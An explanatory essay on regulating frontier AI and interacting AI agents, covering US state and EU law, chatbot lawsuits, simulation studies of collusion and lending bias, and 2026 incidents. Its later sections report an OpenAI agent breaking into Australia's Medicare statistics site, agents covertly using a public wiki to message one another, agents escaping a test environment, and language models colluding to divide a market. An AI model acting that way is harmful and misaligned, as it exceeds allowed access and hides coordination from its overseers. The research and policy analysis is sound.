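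California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

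New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of this. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) identifies two main differences. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and the state's financial regulator can write further rules. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them before they operate a model in the state. DWT says the federal government may challenge both state laws, because the president has ordered agencies to contest state AI rules that they consider too burdensome.

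| Law | Main requirement | Kind of rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Assess and reduce risks, keep documents | Process duty | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Log events, allow a person to stop the system | Design rule | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Evaluate the model, report serious incidents | Process duty | August 2025 |
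| SB 53 and RAISE | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Process duty | January 2026 and January 2027 |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Conduct rule | January 2026 and January 2027 |

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. The withdrawal order doesn't fit any of the four kinds of rule. It applied to particular models, as a design rule might, but it didn't specify in advance which property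 they must have.

Most law on the most advanced models therefore consists of process duties. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* similarly describes RAISE as relying on transparency instead of prescribing technical safeguards. The main exception is the EU's design rules for high-risk systems, which cover particular uses and do not yet apply.

The state laws are stricter than they first appear, because a developer must obey its own framework. If a company promises never to release a model that can help make a virus unless certain filters are in place, it breaks the law by releasing one without them, so its promise is in effect a design rule. But a company that promises less has less to violate, just as a meat plant had no reason to list a danger that was expensive to fix. The fines are also small. The New York State Senate's *Responsible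 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* limits them to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act's framework duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a first fine is always less than 0.2% of a company's yearly revenue.

The state laws would also have missed the GPT-4o update. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy $1 billion of property, in a single incident involving, for example, weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes control. If flattery led a million people to waste $2,000 each, they would lose $2 billion, but not in a single incident. The laws do require a report on any "substantially modified" model, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial. OpenAI had expected the April update to be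 fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance.

Enforcing process duties takes trained staff, as food regulators found, and AI experts are expensive. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025 for all its work, including research and policy. The office pays senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000, while METR, which specialises in testing AI models, pays between $200,000 and $340,000.

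### Regulating uses, models or companies

Lawmakers also have to decide which systems the rules cover. The EU's high-risk category depends mainly on a system's intended use. People might use the same model to write a birthday poem or mark an entrance exam, and only the second use can unfairly keep someone out of university. A rule on marking exams doesn't burden people who use the model to write poems, and education officials already know what a fair exam looks like.

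But the provider states the intended use, and people may use the system for something else. OpenAI admitted that a year before the update, it had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A list of uses written in 2024 could easily have left out the one that made flattery dangerous. And a school that finds a fault in a model it rents can't retrain it.

Regulating the model deals with faults at their source. When OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o, it corrected the problem for every user at once. Some dangers, such as a model's knowledge of how to make weapons, also exist whatever use the developer intended. Deciding which models to cover is difficult, and lawmakers have mostly relied on the amount of computing used in training.

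The European Commission's *Article 51* (2026) presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. A company with 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, would cross the European threshold after about 12 days of training and the state one after about 116. The company can therefore work out beforehand whether the law will apply, and an inspector can check its computing records without judging how capable the model is.

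The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's introductory text, calls it one of the relevant approximations and says that a model's abilities may be better understood after its release. The state laws count the computing used for both initial training and later refinement. They don't count the computing a model uses to answer questions, although Bengio and colleagues say that letting models use more of it has greatly improved their reasoning. Two copies of one model could therefore have the same legal status but quite different abilities. The European Commission can change its threshold and can classify a model below it as a systemic risk.

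Regulating the company covers decisions not tied to any one released model, such as how well it protects model weights from theft or how it uses unreleased models. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from this internal use every three months. A rule on uses would miss these risks because there is no customer, and a rule that applied only when a model went on sale would miss them too.

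Gardhouse and colleagues present the two state laws as an alternative to "artifact-centric" regulation, which governs models and systems as separate technical objects. The shift is only partial, because a company counts as a large frontier developer only if it has both trained a model above the computing threshold and earned enough revenue. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that the laws may miss small firms. A start-up that connects someone else's model to 5,000 customers' bank accounts is outside both laws, however much damage its product could do. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, which may then require further legislation.

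Their main argument is about the EU's Act, which they say assumes that regulators can draw a boundary around a system when it goes on sale, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a clear role. An AI agent can violate all three assumptions. For example, a shopkeeper might use an assistant to sort her email and, months later, let it pay invoices. The model hasn't changed, but a fake invoice can now cost her money, and the law may require no more of anyone than before. If money goes missing, the fault may be as hard to trace as in the earlier example of the pharmacy's agent.

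The Act partly addresses this. Providers of high-risk systems must consider foreseeable misuse, which includes interaction with other AI systems, and a change in a system's intended purpose can count as a substantial modification. But those duties don't apply to an assistant that was never high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to pay more attention to the tools, permissions and interfaces available to agents, and to use contract law, tort law and financial regulation, but they leave the details to later work. Their argument supports adding such rules, but it doesn't make rules on models unnecessary. The vending machine lost money partly because people could talk Claude into bad deals, and a model can have the same weakness in every shop that uses it.

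### Lawsuits over the design of chatbots

RAISE does not let injured people sue under it, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. Families have sued chatbot makers under those laws, often arguing that the product's design was defective.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son died by suicide sued the maker of Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's words are protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict on whether the design was defective.

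The parents of a 16-year-old who died two weeks before the April update sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that the company designed GPT-4o to encourage emotional dependence and rushed its safety tests. Their claim concerns an earlier version of the model, so if they are right, restoring an older version did not remove the danger. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, and several also include complaints about flattery.

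These plaintiffs have one advantage over those suing social media companies, because Section 230 covers what other people write, whereas a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product. But they find it just as hard to prove cause. Under the risk-utility test, a jury would also have to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a safer design. A chatbot that ended every conversation about suicide might protect some users and cut off others who had nobody else to talk to.

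Liability lets courts judge AI faults that no regulator predicted, but it also gives companies a reason to keep quiet. In its account of the April update, OpenAI admitted that it lacked a test for flattery and overruled its testers, and a plaintiff's lawyer could show a jury such an admission. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, which may make developers more candid with the state but leaves families and researchers knowing less about what went wrong.

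## Rules on the environment in which AI agents interact

A developer can test an AI agent thoroughly before release and still not know how it will behave among thousands of others. Suppose 10,000 households use agents that charge their electric cars when power is cheapest. Each agent works as intended and saves its owner money. But if the price drops at midnight, all the cars start charging at once. At 7 kilowatts each, they draw 70 megawatts, which could overload the local network. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe a similar danger, in which agents that trade electricity move as a herd and make the market more volatile.

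Regulators could set rules for the places where AI agents interact, such as a marketplace, a payment network or a bank's own computer system. Price limits on stock exchanges already work this way.

### Lending agents that pass every check

De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, prove that agents can each pass a fairness check and still treat a group of people unfairly. All three work at the AI laboratory of the bank Santander. Their argument goes as follows:

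1. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one group has short credit histories, so the bank's estimates for its members are less certain.
2. Each agent estimates an applicant's score, subtracts a penalty that grows with the uncertainty, and approves the loan if the result reaches a threshold.
3. The bank checks that each agent gives the same decision to any two applicants with the same final score. Every agent passes on every decision.
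4. The penalty is larger for people with short histories, so fewer of them reach the threshold. If the bank has also promised to keep the gap in approval rates small, its agents can break that promise without any of them failing its check.

Suppose the estimates in both groups follow the same bell curve, with an average of 610 points and a standard deviation of 50, and the bank lends at 600 or above. The uncertainty is 10 points for long histories and 30 for short ones. An agent that subtracts half the uncertainty approves 54% of people with long histories and 46% of those with short ones. An agent that subtracts twice the uncertainty approves 42% of people with long histories and 16% of those with short ones.

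The proof would work with a single agent, so strictly it shows only that the check was too weak. The agents interact in a simulation, where 200 of them respond to the same signal about loan losses and grow more cautious together. Over 400 steps, the gap in approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, and no agent failed its check. However, the simulation raises the agents' caution by a small random amount as it runs, so the growing gap is largely built in. The agents were also simple formulas, not language models, and the applicants were simulated.

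Suppose each of three lenders refuses 54% of applicants with short credit histories. If the lenders judge independently, about 16% of these applicants get three refusals. If all three buy the same score from one supplier, 54% do. Each lender's refusal rate is the same in both cases, but with the shared score, more than three times as many applicants cannot borrow from any of the three.

Permissions that are reasonable individually can also cause harm in combination. A bank might let one agent read customers' income records and let another email outside companies. If the first can pass text to the second, the records can leave the bank. Testing every combination in advance soon becomes impractical, because 200 agents form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three.

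De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues therefore want banks to monitor the agents' combined results while they work. In their simulation, whenever the approval gap passed 5 points, a monitor reduced the authority of a tenth of the agents and brought their caution back down. The gap then stayed at about 5.2 points. But this monitor was given the exact gap, whereas a real bank may not know which group each applicant belongs to. The simulation also leaves out the cost to the bank.

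The researchers also tested a monitor that compares the overall pattern of agents' decisions with the expected pattern. In a simulation, it typically gave a warning 65 steps before agents began breaking a rule too often, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that only counted forbidden actions. The simulation favoured the pattern monitor because the researchers had built it so that harmless decisions changed first.

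Fair-lending law already covers part of this problem. American courts can look at a bank's pattern of lending without having to identify a faulty agent, so the law works much like an outcome rule. But courts apply it to one lender at a time, and in the example of the three lenders, each one's figures are the same whether or not they share a score.

### AI firms with no rules, a written ban and enforced rules

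In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether rules imposed from outside can change what agents do together. They put language models in charge of two firms that sold the same two products. In each round, both firms decided how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The models saw past quantities, prices and profits, kept notes, and had instructions to maximise long-run profit.

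The firms in this game can collude by dividing the market. Suppose one firm can make product A for $40 and product B for $50, and the other has the reverse costs. The price of each product is $100, minus 50 cents for every unit sold. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. The price is about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800. Either firm could then earn another $200 in a single round by also making 20 units of its rival's product, so the division lasts only if neither does this.

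Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, each model's instructions included an unenforced ban on coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production, with a warning that someone might be watching.

In the third, a separate program enforced a set of published rules, using fixed thresholds and no AI. Each round, it checked the public figures for signs of collusion, such as firms changing output together or one firm dominating a product. It first gave a warning, then imposed fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and could finally remove a firm from the market for several rounds. Firms that behaved well for two rounds earned credits that reduced their fines. Every firm could see its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

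The researchers ran each condition 90 times, 15 times for each of six pairings of OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored collusion from 0 to 4 based on how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with ordinary competition.

| Result | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
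| Runs with severe collusion (score of 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion (3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban did not reliably lower the average score. When GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, the score was 3.60 with the ban and 2.93 without it. When Grok-4 Fast ran both, it was 2.40 with the ban and 3.20 without it. The enforced rules lowered the score for all six pairings.

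This experiment tests enforcement as much as design. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, removed firms 12 times, and acted in 81 of the 90 runs, so publishing the rules was not enough to make the firms comply. Because nobody enforced the written ban, its failure doesn't show that enforced conduct rules fail. The third condition also combined monitoring, fines and advice, which included telling firms to spread their output across both products, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

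The size of a fine matters because a firm will compare it with the gain from colluding. In the example, dividing the market earns each firm an extra $356 a round. A 35% fine on $1,800 is $630, which is enough to deter collusion if the program catches every round of it. If the program catches only half, the fine averages $315 a round and collusion is still profitable. At that detection rate, a 75% fine would average $675, which would be enough.

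Another problem is that the score measures specialisation and dominance, two of the things the program punished. If each firm in the example made 30 units of each product, the price would still be $70 and each firm would earn $1,500, more than under competition, but the score would be zero. The program might have flagged firms whose output stayed so similar, but the score alone can't show whether buyers got lower prices. Total profit did fall by 16%, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the fines.

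A simulation with two firms can show that AI models divide a market without being told to, and that outside penalties can make this less common. It is much weaker evidence about a market with hundreds of firms, private contracts and new competitors. The program that imposed the penalties could also see everything the firms sold and take their profits immediately. An online marketplace can monitor and penalize its sellers in nearly this way, but a competition authority can't. The researchers also chose the fines using trial runs of the same game, though they fixed them before the main runs.

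### Identity, logs, limits, pauses and prices

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) adapts the methods that governments use against human cartels for use with AI agents. Many of its proposals depend on identifying agents, because a platform can't punish an agent it can't recognise. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues want banks to keep a register of each agent's owner, purpose, version and underlying model. Other researchers have proposed digital identities that nobody can forge.

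Idowu and colleagues point out that a company can copy a banned agent, change it slightly and release it under a new name at almost no cost. A platform could avoid this by penalizing the agent's owner. But then every owner would have to identify themselves, which would burden small firms and reduce the privacy of someone whose agent is looking up an illness.

Activity logs help investigators trace a harm, but they soon grow too long for people to read. A thousand agents that each take 1,000 actions a day produce a million entries daily. Reading them all would take 2,000 people checking 500 entries each, so most of the checking has to be automatic. Idowu and colleagues suggest adding random audits, which make it harder for agents to behave well only when they are likely to be checked. If the agents belong to different companies, nobody may hold the full record, and sharing logs could reveal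 customers' data or business secrets.

Usage limits can restrict how much an agent spends, which tools it uses or how many messages it sends. A platform can also limit what agents learn about one another by making them submit offers at the same time, as in a sealed-bid auction. Regulators have imposed similar limits on information among human firms. For example, the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing price increases they had not committed to.

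The main drawback of such rules is lost cooperation. Suppose ten delivery companies use agents that warn one another about closed roads, and the same messages could carry prices. If the platform limits messages to a road's name and reopening time, the agents can no longer warn one another about ice. They might still signal prices through the timing of their messages, so the rule could block useful warnings without preventing price coordination. Idowu and colleagues say that how to tell harmful coordination from helpful coordination depends on the setting, and that nobody may know what normal competition looks like in a new market.

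They also suggest mixing agents built on different models, and cite a simulation in which this reduced collusion. But in the Institutional AI experiment, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, so the evidence for a rule requiring variety is conflicting.

An automatic pause stops agents when activity passes a threshold, much like a trading halt in a stock market. Idowu and colleagues also want a person to be able to freeze the whole system. A pause can interrupt people who have done nothing wrong, such as someone whose agent has paid for a flight but not yet booked the hotel. If agents can predict a pause, they may rush to act before it, as investors do before a trading halt, according to the theory of the magnet effect.

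A price for a shared resource lets each user decide how much to use. Suppose a clinic's booking site can handle 100,000 requests an hour, and 2,000 patients have agents that check for cancelled appointments once a minute. Together the agents send 120,000 requests an hour, and the site fails for everyone. A limit of 30 requests an hour for each agent would cut the total to 60,000, but a patient could get round it by running several agents. If the clinic instead charged one cent a request, running more agents wouldn't avoid the charge. Checking every minute would cost 60 cents an hour and checking every ten minutes would cost 6 cents, so patients with less urgent needs would probably check less often. But the charge would also favour patients with more money.

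### What agents did in 2026

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents that the government released to parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent had first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency.

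OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to report the breach, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later.

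Environment rules would have helped only in part. An agent that gets past a website's security may also get past its identity check. OpenAI found the breach through its logs, but it took almost two months to find the relevant ones. OpenAI could have limited the agent to published pages and made a person approve anything else. That would have slowed down some legitimate research, and the agency would still have had to repair its site. A reporting deadline would have dealt with the delay more directly. Under a 72-hour limit like the one in New York's new law, the agency would have heard about the breach by about 15 August.

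*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI agents took over the wiki to communicate with one another, using it as a message board, and that the company did not disclose this for weeks. A developer that limits messages between its agents therefore has to consider every public page they can write to. According to CTech, other OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment in July and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later said that its practices for disclosing such behaviour "need to expand".

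Public records don't show how common such incidents are. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Companies that took part in an assessment in February and March 2026 shared only two more, anonymously. These numbers depend heavily on which companies publish, so they don't show whose agents misbehave most.

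The Medicare, wiki and Hugging Face cases all involved one company's agents. They show that agents can go beyond their instructions, but not that agents acceptable on their own cause harm together when they come from competing companies. The evidence for that still comes mostly from simulations and simpler pricing software.

### Who could impose the rules

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort agents by who governs them. The Australian government paid for this work and published it in August, a month before learning of the breach. A company that runs all the agents in a system, such as a bank with its own lending agents, can impose any of the rules above. Companies that share a platform have to agree on rules, and none can control the whole system alone. On the open internet, no central authority governs every agent.

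A government could require the first two groups to adopt such rules, and binding rules already cover share trading. Banks are another natural starting point because their supervisors could inspect a register or a log. American regulators revised their guidance on the risks of banks' models in April 2026, and de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues read it as covering risks from interacting models. They also point to Singapore's framework for AI agents and a standards initiative at America's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Neither is law, but both favour monitoring agents while they run, limiting their independence and making clear who is accountable.

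Australia plans to go further. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reports that a government review made 18 recommendations, including duties to report misaligned AI behaviour and possible criminal liability for companies that fail to prevent harm. The government wants a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The new laws are expected to start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

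These are mainly process duties and conduct rules for AI companies, and they don't change the environment in which agents interact. But the government runs its own websites, so it could require agents to identify themselves there and limit the number of requests they make, without a new law. An agent that poses as a human visitor would still be hard to detect.
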